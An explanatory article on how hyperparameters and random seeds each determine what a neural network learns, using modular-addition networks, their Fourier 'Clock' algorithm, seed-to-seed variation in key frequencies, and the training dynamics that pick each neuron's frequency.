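# What hyperparameters and random seeds each decide about the algorithm a neural network learns

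## What can stay the same and what can differ between two training runs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Whoever trains a network first chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers, their width and the size of each adjustment. Training also uses random numbers, and a whole number called the random seed determines which ones. Running the same program twice with the same hyperparameters but different seeds produces two different networks. They usually score about equally well and often solve the task by the same kind of procedure, but almost none of their weights match.

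When researchers study how a trained network works, their findings may hold for every network that the same settings produce, or only for that one. This depends a good deal on how much detail they use to describe the network.

### Training, settings and seeds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output, where θ stands for the whole list of weights. The task enters as a loss L(θ), a number that is large when the outputs fit the examples badly. The plainest learning rule is gradient descent:

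θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. To reduce the loss, each training step subtracts η times this slope from the weight, where η is the learning rate. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w that starts at 0, the loss is (w − 3)² and η = 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Any other start also leads to 3. If the loss is (w² − 9)² instead, it has two lowest points, 3 and −3. With a small enough learning rate, a positive start leads to 3 and a negative start leads to −3. The loss of a real network has an enormous number of low points, so the start matters there too.

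Hyperparameters, in the broad sense that includes the architecture, are all the settings a person fixes before training: width and depth, the optimizer (the exact rule for updating the weights), the learning rate, the weight decay (which steadily pulls all weights towards zero), and the number of steps. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) uses "configuration" to mean the dataset and everything else training needs except the seed. A configuration defines a probability distribution over trained networks, and each run draws one network from it.

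The seed is the starting point of a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a run is repeatable, but only if the rest of the environment is also the same, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes. The program uses the random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples, which training usually goes through in small batches and in a new order on each pass. The numbers may also determine the data split, which is the division between examples the network trains on and examples the researcher holds back for testing. They also control dropout, a technique that sets some internal values to zero at random during training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats these as distinct sources of variation.

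Experiments that compare "different seeds" don't all vary the same things. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) changed both the starting weights and the data order of their language models. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) kept the data split fixed and used seeds to vary only the starting weights. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the training code accidentally didn't pass the seed to the code that shuffled the data, so the runs in each group saw the examples in the same order.

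Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused more disagreement among networks of similar accuracy than changing the data order or the dropout pattern. The gap was much smaller on images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

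### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number n and keeping the remainder. For example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 is 2, as on a clock. A network for this task takes two numbers and gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. Its answer is the number with the highest logit. There are few possible inputs (12,769 pairs for a modulus of 113), and researchers have worked out the learned procedure from the weights. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a network that represents numbers by sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities. The network relied on a handful of key frequencies. Removing those cut its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

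Sines and cosines are coordinates of points on a circle. If we place each number a from 0 to n − 1 at the angle 360° × k × a / n, adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind round the circle.

For example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 can be calculated with frequency 1 or frequency 5. With frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart on a circle, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. With frequency 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so 8 is at 1,200°, which is equivalent to 120°, and 6 is again at 180°. These angles add to 300°, which is the position of 2 on this circle because 2 × 150° = 300°. Both calculations place the numbers on a circle, add the angles and look up the result, but they arrange the numbers differently.

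Some frequencies don't work alone. With frequency 2 and modulus 12, the numbers 2 and 8 both land on 120°, so the lookup cannot separate them. A prime modulus p avoids this. Frequencies k and p − k are mirror images, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different ones, or 56 for p = 113. Trained networks use several frequencies together, and they can combine the two points in more than one way. Whether these ways amount to different algorithms is in dispute.

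*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports six training runs with different seeds. Each run trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, on addition modulo 113, with the same width, weight decay and 30% share of pairs for training. The five strongest frequencies varied from seed to seed, but the overall distribution of certain geometric measurements across those frequencies recurred.

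### Levels of description

Whether two runs gave "the same" network has no single answer, because there are several levels at which to compare them.

| Level | Two networks match if | For two networks that add modulo p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | every weight is equal | practically never |
| Weights up to reordering | renumbering the neurons of one gives the other | practically never |
| Features | they represent the same properties of the input | if they use the same key frequencies |
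| Algorithm class | they carry out the same steps | if both add angles on circles, at whatever frequencies |
| Input-output function | they give the same output for every input | if all logits agree or, more loosely, all answers |
| Accuracy | they get the same share of answers right | if, for example, both are always right |

The gap between the top two rows comes from a symmetry. A hidden neuron, a unit between input and output, multiplies the input by its incoming weights w, adds a constant b, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights a. A layer of N such neurons computes the sum of a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j) over j from 1 to N, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. For example, consider a layer where σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and which has one neuron with w = 2, b = 0, a = 3 and another with w = 1, b = −1,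 a = 5. For x = 2, they contribute 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 1 = 5, for a total of 17. Swapping the neurons changes the list of weights from (2, 0, 3, 1, −1, 5) to (1, −1, 5, 2, 0, 3), but the output stays the same for every x.

A layer of 512 different neurons has 512! possible orderings, more than 10^1166, and all of them compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and a related one for activation functions like ReLU, where doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. Much of the difference between the weights from two training runs therefore has no effect on what the networks compute.

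In language models, researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of a network's internal values. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the feature directions of two networks trained from different seeds match only after a suitable rotation aligns the two spaces. Anyone who claims that two networks "have the same features" therefore needs to specify which transformations they allow in the comparison.

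Other papers divide the levels slightly differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes functional, algorithmic, representational and implementation universality, and likens these to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recasts Marr's levels as many-to-one maps, in which many physical states correspond to one algorithm and many algorithms to one input-output function. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks, so the rows of the table are best treated only as useful distinctions.

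The rows form two sequences that both start from the weights. One goes through features to the algorithm class, and the other goes through logits and answers to accuracy. A match in one sequence doesn't guarantee a match in the other. Two networks can share an algorithm class but have different logits, because the class doesn't specify the frequencies, which affect the logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the logits of modular-addition networks from different seeds correlated at only 0.446, although these networks depended on their leading frequencies in the same way.

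Accuracy is the coarsest level at which to compare training runs, and it misses the most differences. Apicella and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of a few tenths of a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks of near-equal accuracy gave different answers.

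### Lawful, contingent and statistical

Let D be a chosen description of the trained network, and let h be the hyperparameters together with the task and data. Write P(d | h) for the share of seeds for which the description comes out as d. The conditional entropy measures how spread out D is over seeds, in bits:

H(D | h) = −Σ P(d | h) log₂ P(d | h), summed over the possible outcomes d

A property is lawful if H(D | h) = 0, so that every seed gives the same outcome, and contingent if H(D | h) > 0. The one-weight example with the loss (w² − 9)² has a property of each kind. If half of all seeds start w above zero and half below, the final w is 3 or −3 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. The final w² is 9 for every seed, so its entropy is 0 bits.

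For modular addition the contrast is larger. There are 3,819,816 ways to pick five frequencies out of 56. If all were equally likely, the choice would carry about 21.9 bits. If every one of those networks added angles on circles, the algorithm class would carry none. (Real networks need not pick all sets equally often, in which case the first figure is lower.)

If one description can be computed from another, its entropy is no higher than the other's. Lawful features would therefore imply a lawful algorithm class, while contingent features leave open whether the class is lawful. Researchers debate a closely related question under the name of universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines weak universality as networks converging on algorithms or recurring computational patterns even when they encode them differently, and strong universality as their internal representations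 converging too.

A property that varies from seed to seed can still have a stable distribution over seeds. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and found that 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly. The result for that image has 0.94 bits of entropy, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, so knowing the hyperparameters barely helps predict it for a single run. But another 60,000 runs would almost certainly give a share within one percentage point of the first. The hyperparameters determine this distribution, and changing them can shift it in an orderly way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew mostly gradually with size.

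Small samples make a property look more consistent across training runs than it is. If one run in ten is an exception, a sample of six runs has a 53% chance of including no exceptions, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Many studies of networks' internals use far fewer.

### Seed-dependent does not mean unpredictable

H(D | h) measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only the settings. If they also know the starting weights, the data order and every other random ingredient, ordinary training leaves no uncertainty. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a dynamical system in which the final weights depend only on the initial ones once the training noise is fixed. Whether anyone can work out the result without running the training is a separate, practical question.

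Differences between runs can sometimes be traced to the starting weights or the data order. In the one-weight example, the sign of the starting weight is enough to predict the result. Similarly, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that when two-layer networks start from small weights, a small part of a neuron's starting weights determines which frequency comes to dominate it. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network learned arithmetic modulo 9,973 from examples in one fixed random order, and the frequencies that emerged reflected the periodic structure of that order.

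In other cases no shortcut is known. Kwok and colleagues copied a network early in training, changed as little as a single weight in the copy, and trained both with identical noise. The two networks reliably ended in separate low-loss regions. The same change had much less effect later in training. This does not contradict the result of He and colleagues, because these were larger networks on other tasks and the two results concern different levels of detail. Many nearby starting points share the same neuron frequency, so a forecast of the frequency can still be right despite small errors that would make a forecast of the exact weights wrong.

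## What do networks that learn modular addition share across seeds?

In grokking, which researchers first reported in 2022, a small network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on unseen ones until, many training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen examples jumps. To find out what had changed inside the network, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They found a procedure they could write as a formula, then checked whether four other seeds had led to the same one.

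### The Clock algorithm

The transformer had one layer with 512 hidden neurons. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The first stage is the embedding, a table with 128 adjustable numbers for each possible input. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the table into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies were strong, and the later stages made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these five frequencies k, the table supplies cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), the coordinates of the input a on a circle.

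The middle of the network adds the angles. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, the trigonometric identities are:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the earlier example of 8 + 6 modulo 12 at frequency 1, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0). The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.866, which are the coordinates of 60°, the position of 2. Both identities multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, so a network that only added its inputs could not compute them. In the transformer, the products come partly from attention, which multiplies information from each input by a weight that depends on the inputs, and partly from the hidden neurons.

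The last stage scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the sum. It does this for every key frequency and adds up the results:

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the key frequencies k

Here α_k is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. Later papers call this procedure the Clock algorithm to distinguish it from the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

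The formula explained 95% of the variance in the transformer's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula leaves out had slightly raised the loss. They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time and found that the network needed each of the five key frequencies and none of the other 51. Keeping only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies halved the loss. Deleting those directions raised it to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability.

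The match is less close for individual neurons. A simple expression in one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

### The same procedure at different frequencies

The other four runs used the same settings, and all four networks had learned the Clock algorithm.

| Run | Key frequencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 4 |
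| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 3 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 4 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 4 |

Removing the key frequencies from these four networks raised their losses from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered the losses. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each occur in two of the five runs. If each run's frequencies were random, we would expect 2.8 such repeats, so these runs show no sign that some frequencies are more likely than others, although five runs could reveal only a large difference.

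The number of frequencies also varies across seeds, but much less than which frequencies the network uses. The five counts in the table, treated as a distribution, have an entropy of about 1.4 bits, compared with 18.5 bits for a random choice of four frequencies out of 56.

Changing the settings within reason didn't change the algorithm either. Nanda and colleagues varied the share of pairs used for training, the depth and the modulus, and every network that had trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the same method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained plain networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, meaning the optimizer and the way the network computes each neuron's training signal. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier computation, and none produced the Pizza algorithm.

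A transformer can learn a related method for modular multiplication. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that approximately does this. Its embedding arranges the numbers on circles by exponent, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the network then adds angles as before.

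### Why one frequency is not enough

With a prime modulus, a single frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. For p = 59 and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score cos(360°/59) = 0.994.

Another single frequency has the same problem with a different wrong answer. For p = 113 and frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answer is eight places from the correct one and scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. Other wrong answers still score fairly high on both frequencies, and further frequencies rule those out.

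The table below works this out for p = 59, with every wave at strength 1. (Frequency 44 is the mirror image of 15.)

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Distance from correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 1 place | 0.006 |
| 1, 17 | 2 | 1.729 | 7 places | 0.271 |
| 1, 17, 3 | 3 | 2.183 | 3 places | 0.817 |
| 1, 17, 3, 44 | 4 | 2.768 | 4 places | 1.232 |

The softmax turns the gap between two logits into a ratio of probabilities. If each wave has strength A and the gap at strength 1 is g, the correct answer is e^(Ag) times as probable as the best wrong one. Making it 100 times as probable takes a strength of about 813 with a single wave, but only 3.7 each with four waves. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it strongly favours using four waves.

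Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, isolated one, two or three of the circles that a trained network had learned. One circle couldn't do the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, did find one-frequency networks, but only rarely and at the edge of the range of settings they searched.

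### All the frequencies, or a handful

If more frequencies give a wider gap, a network might be expected to learn all of them. Some do. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights by hand that solve the task with the full set. Each hidden neuron has one frequency and adds a wave in a to a wave in b, each with its own phase (a shift along the wave). The network then squares the result. With ω = 2πk/p and phases φ and ψ, squaring produces this cross term:

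2 cos(ωa + φ) cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The first part on the right contains the sum a + b. If the neuron's outgoing weight for answer c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ), multiplying the two gives ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) plus terms that still depend on the phases. With many neurons whose phases are spread evenly, those terms cancel, leaving the same cosine as in the Clock formula. They cancel more completely as the network gets wider.

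Summing this cosine over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one. For p = 59, those sums are 29 and −0.5.

Trained networks of this type also learn the full set of frequencies. He et al. trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, and its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers, proving that a wide enough network with one hidden layer learns every frequency. For adding two numbers modulo 59, the proof applies to networks with at least 232 neurons.

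McCracken and colleagues traced the transformer's small number of frequencies, only five out of 56, to two settings. Their baseline was a plain network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. For modulus n, a one-hot input is a list of n entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else. These networks learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, or about 30 on average for moduli from 59 to 66. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding before the single hidden layer cut the number to a handful. Nanda's transformer had such an embedding.

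Smaller changes to the settings also move the count:

- Among networks with embeddings, McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies as they added neurons or layers.
- Ding and colleagues found more frequencies as they raised the embedding dimension (the length of the list for each number) from 16 to 128. "Width" can therefore push the count either way, depending on which part of the network gets wider.
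- In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the networks trained with weight decay had between two and five key frequencies. Those trained with dropout instead had between five and nine.
- In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, standard training with the Adam optimizer gave networks that needed their 6.7 strongest input frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy. Under a rule called deep feedback control, they needed 9.3.

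Some of these papers count frequencies by looking for peaks in the weights, while others count how many the network needs to keep working, so the figures are best compared within a paper.

### How many frequencies are sufficient?

McCracken and colleagues also derived an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. They model the score of an answer as a sum of m cosines, all equally strong, with frequencies drawn at random. Their Theorem 4.7 concerns the event that the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It gives this event a probability of at least ρ if

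m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Suppose we want even odds (ρ = 0.5) of a gap of at least a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1). The second term in the numerator is then ln 1 = 0, and the denominator is ln(31.4) − 1 = 2.447. For n = 59, the numerator is 2 × 4.078 = 8.155, so m must exceed 3.33 and the network needs 4 frequencies. For n = 590, m must exceed 5.21, so it needs 6. Making the modulus ten times larger raises the lower bound on m by only about 1.9.

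The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with n because a wrong answer can rival the correct one only if it lands near the peak of every wave at once. Each extra frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor. The number of wrong answers grows in proportion to n, so a number of frequencies proportional to ln n is enough to keep the chance of any such coincidence from growing.

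The proof is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola near its peak and treats the random frequencies as points spread evenly through a cube. Its last step also uses a rough approximation that makes the result conservative. Before that step, the calculation gives three random frequencies about a 77% chance of success for n = 59, which fits what Ding and colleagues saw when they isolated three circles.

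McCracken and colleagues trained plain networks with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies very well. But the curves don't isolate the effect of the modulus, because other settings changed along with it. For the plain networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest.

### What causes the drop?

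Theorem 4.7 gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which can differ from the number a network learns in training. A one-hot network with n = 59 learns 29 frequencies, though four would be enough. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why an embedding or a second layer changes the number learned.

Ding and colleagues had earlier suggested that frequencies compete for the embedding's limited dimensions, as species compete for resources. This fits their finding that networks with larger embeddings keep more frequencies, but a shortage of dimensions can't by itself explain the competition. Each frequency's circle takes up two dimensions, so all 56 circles for p = 113 would fit in the 128 dimensions of Nanda's embedding.

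More recent work on training dynamics mostly covers the one-hot case. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyse a network with one hidden layer in which every neuron has its own weight for every input number. In their approximation, each neuron develops independently, and weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must cross to survive in a neuron. He and colleagues likewise describe a competition inside each neuron. Independence would explain why hundreds of neurons with random starting weights together cover every frequency.

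An embedding breaks this independence, because all the neurons read from the same table. A frequency that becomes stronger than the others in the table early in training is easier for every neuron to use, and weight decay shrinks the frequencies that few neurons use. This seems the most natural explanation for the drop, but it is a conjecture, and networks with one-hot inputs and a second hidden layer would need a separate argument.

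### What is left for the seed

In networks with an embedding, the settings largely determine the number of frequencies, to within one or two, and the seed determines which frequencies appear. A researcher who knows the settings of Nanda's transformer can predict that another run will use the Clock algorithm with about four frequencies, but not whether frequency 42 will be one of them.

One-hot networks with one hidden layer learn the full set of frequencies whatever the seed. The seed instead influences which neuron learns which frequency. In the network that He and colleagues trained, each of the 512 neurons learned one of 11 frequencies. If each neuron's frequency were independent and equally likely to be any of the 11, specifying the full assignment would take about 1,771 bits.

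Most of that disappears if we ignore the order of the neurons, which has no effect on the output. That leaves the phases of the waves and the number of neurons at each frequency. The neuron counts would carry about 46 bits under the same assumption. Both the counts and the phases vary within limits. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a network with 1,024 neurons, trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, in which every frequency had nearly the same number of neurons. He and colleagues found that the phases within a frequency were spread almost evenly round the circle, which Gromov's construction needs for the unwanted terms to cancel.

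## How do the starting weights decide which frequency a neuron learns?

He and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of training, that a neuron's starting weights alone determine which frequency it learns in a one-hot network, and they gave the rule for finding that frequency.

### A neuron as a sum of waves

In their network of 512 neurons, which adds modulo p = 23, each neuron has 23 input weights θ, one for each number, and applies them to both inputs. It also has 23 output weights ξ, one for each possible answer. For inputs x and y, the neuron adds this amount to the logit of answer j:

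ξ[j] · σ(θ[x] + θ[y])

The main experiments used ReLU for σ and trained on all 529 pairs, with no weight decay. Before training, a plot of one neuron's 23 input weights looks like noise. After training, the neuron's input and output weights follow cosine waves of the same frequency.

The noise already contains that wave. Any list of 23 numbers is exactly equal to a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency k:

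θ[j] = constant + Σ α_k cos(2πkj/p + φ_k)

ξ[j] = constant + Σ β_k cos(2πkj/p + ψ_k)

The magnitudes α and β are the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ are their shifts. Four numbers for each of the 11 frequencies, plus the two constants, make 46. This equals the number of weights, and describing the neuron by its waves instead of its weights loses no information. A random start gives a neuron some of every frequency, and training then has to turn this mixture into a single wave.

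How useful a wave is depends on how its two phases fit together. Suppose that σ squares its input, as the theory assumes, and write ω for 2πk/p. As in Gromov's hand-built network, squaring the sum of the two input waves and multiplying it by the output wave then gives a term that contains x + y:

½ α²β cos(ω(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ)

The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ, measured in radians (a full turn is 2π, or about 6.28). If D = 0, the wave peaks at the correct answer, j = x + y. If D = π, the wave is lowest there, and the neuron lowers the correct answer's score. In the trained network, every neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, so D was almost 0.

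D is an angle, so a value just below 2π is as good as one just above 0. The relevant distance is the shorter way around the circle, min(D, 2π − D). The paper's main text has "max" instead of "min" in one place, but the proofs use the minimum. From here on, D means this distance, which lies between 0 and π.

### Why each frequency evolves on its own

A neuron's weight updates normally depend on all the other neurons, because the gradient depends on the probabilities that the whole network assigns to the answers. When all the weights are very small, though, every logit is close to zero and every answer has a probability of about 1/p, so each neuron evolves almost independently of the others. The proof requires starting weights much smaller than M^(−1/3), where M is the number of neurons. For 512 neurons, M^(−1/3) is 1/8.

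The frequencies within a neuron separate for a different reason. The gradient sums products of waves over all the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the products of two waves with different frequencies add up to zero. With p = 5, for example, the cosine wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, and the wave of frequency 2 has the values 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309 and −0.809. Multiplying them value by value gives 1 and four values of −0.25, which add up to zero. Multiplying the frequency-1 wave by itself gives values that add up to 2.5, or p/2. Each frequency therefore contributes only to its own gradient, provided the sum covers every number.

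Training a network of 512 neurons has now become 512 × 11 = 5,632 separate problems, each with only four changing quantities: α, β, φ and ψ.

### The growth equations

Averaged over all pairs of inputs, one frequency in one neuron adds ½ α²β cos D to the logit of the correct answer. While the weights are small, reducing the loss amounts to increasing this quantity, and its slopes give the growth equations:

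dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

Here t is training time, which the theory treats as continuous. (The main text prints a minus sign inside the brackets of the third equation. The derivation in the appendix gives a plus.)

According to the first two equations, the magnitudes grow fastest when the phases are aligned, because cos D is then 1. They stop changing at D = π/2 and shrink when D is larger. A larger value of either magnitude also makes the other change faster, because α changes at a rate proportional to αβ, and β at a rate proportional to α².

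In the third equation, the input phase turns at a rate of 2pβ sin D, which counts double because D contains 2φ. The output phase turns the opposite way at a rate of p(α²/β) sin D. This brings 2φ and ψ together, so D falls towards 0 unless it starts at exactly π, which has probability zero.

This creates a feedback loop in which a smaller D makes the magnitudes grow faster, and larger magnitudes make D fall faster. A frequency that starts with D above π/2 is delayed because its magnitudes shrink until D reaches π/2, and only then grow. By symmetry, they return to their starting size when D has fallen to π minus its starting value. For example, a frequency that starts at D = 2.5 regains its original magnitudes at D = 0.64.

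If α and β start at the same small value κ, the equations also imply a conservation law. With R = β/κ, the factor by which β has grown:

sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1))

When β has doubled, the denominator is 2 × 7 = 14, so sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value. So most of the alignment happens before the weights have grown much. A web article by He and colleagues shows this in a run with squared activation and κ = 0.02, in which each neuron started with a single frequency. One neuron's magnitudes stayed nearly flat until its phases aligned at around step 4,000, then rose steeply.

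### Two frequencies in the same neuron

Consider two frequencies that start with equal magnitudes, one with a misalignment of 0.1 radians and the other with 1.0. The cosines of these angles are 0.995 and 0.540, so the better-aligned frequency starts out growing 1.84 times as fast. The conservation law gives D for any amount of growth, which leaves a single equation for each frequency to solve numerically:

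| Growth of better-aligned frequency | Growth of the other | Ratio | Their misalignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | 1 | 0.100 and 1.000 |
| ×1.2 | ×1.14 | 1.06 | 0.044 and 0.49 |
| ×2 | ×1.73 | 1.16 | 0.007 and 0.098 |
| ×5 | ×3.5 | 1.4 | 0.0004 and 0.011 |
| ×10 | ×5.2 | 1.9 | both below 0.004 |
| ×100 | ×9.8 | 10 | both below 0.001 |

The difference in alignment disappears early. By the time the leading frequency has doubled in size, the other has a misalignment of only 0.098, and its cosine is 0.995, the leader's starting value. But it is now 14% smaller than the leader, which keeps it behind. Once a frequency has aligned, its growth rate is close to 2pβ², so doubling its size quadruples its growth rate, and a small lead widens.

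With this kind of growth, the leader reaches infinity in a finite time, when the other frequency is only about 11 times its original size. A real network leaves the small-weight regime long before that, and how far ahead the leader is by then depends on κ. If the equations held until the weights reached 0.2, starting at κ = 0.02 would give tenfold growth and a ratio of 1.9 between the leader and the other frequency, while starting at κ = 0.002 would give hundredfold growth and a ratio of 10. The equations explain which frequency takes the lead better than they explain why the others end up near zero.

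### The winning frequency

He and colleagues compare a neuron's frequencies to lottery tickets drawn at the start. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitudes, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate (Corollary 6.1). They also prove that ranking the frequencies by β at any moment gives the same order as ranking them by initial alignment.

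One frequency comes to dominate a neuron in a time of order log p / (pκ), so smaller starting weights make the process slower. This bound holds with probability approaching 1 as p grows. The exceptions include neurons whose two best-aligned frequencies start almost equally aligned, so one takes longer to dominate. Such near-ties are uncommon. If 11 misalignments are drawn uniformly between 0 and π, the smallest is 0.26 on average and the next smallest is 0.52.

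The assumption of equal magnitudes matters a lot. In the growth equations, doubling a frequency's starting α and β makes it follow the same trajectory twice as fast. A frequency that starts at D = 0.1 reaches infinity after a time of 0.624/(pκ), and one that starts at D = 1.0 takes 0.670/(pκ). The second would therefore win if its starting magnitudes were more than about 7% larger. Even a frequency that starts at D = π/2, where it isn't growing at first, needs starting magnitudes only 21% larger to beat one that starts perfectly aligned.

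Ordinary starting weights easily produce differences of this size. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of each wave's magnitude is 52% of the mean. The initial magnitudes should then often matter more than the misalignments, unless a misalignment is close to π. Consistent with this, in simulations by He and colleagues with varied starting values, frequencies that started large and well aligned grew most, and those that started with a misalignment near π stayed small whatever their initial magnitude. In the web article's example of a single neuron, frequency 7 had the smallest misalignment and a fairly large magnitude, and it pulled away from the other ten after about 1,000 steps.

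Because the neurons evolve separately, forecasting the frequency of one neuron takes no simulation of the other 511.

### What the neurons compute together

With random phases, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the 11 frequencies. If 512 neurons learn their frequencies independently, the chance that any frequency is missing is less than 1 in 10^19. With 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would be missing on average. Only a wide network therefore reliably contains all 11.

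He and colleagues also calculated what the full set computes, assuming squared activation, the same number of neurons N at every frequency, evenly spread phases, and the same value a for the product of the magnitudes in each neuron. The logit of answer j is then aN/2 times the following sum:

- −1 for every answer
- p/2 if j is the correct answer, x + y
- p/4 if j equals 2x, and p/4 if j equals 2y (all modulo p)

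For 3 + 7 modulo 23, the correct answer, 10, gets an output of 10.5. The answers 6 and 14, which are twice the two inputs, get 4.75 each, and all others get −1. These two false peaks appear because both inputs pass through the same weights. Squaring the wave for x alone produces a term in 2x with phase 2φ, which lines up with the output weights as the term in x + y does. The gap between the correct answer and the false peaks grows as the weights grow.

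This formula doesn't depend on which neuron learned which frequency. To the extent that a real network meets the balance conditions, changing the seed changes the draws within individual neurons but not the function the neurons add up to.

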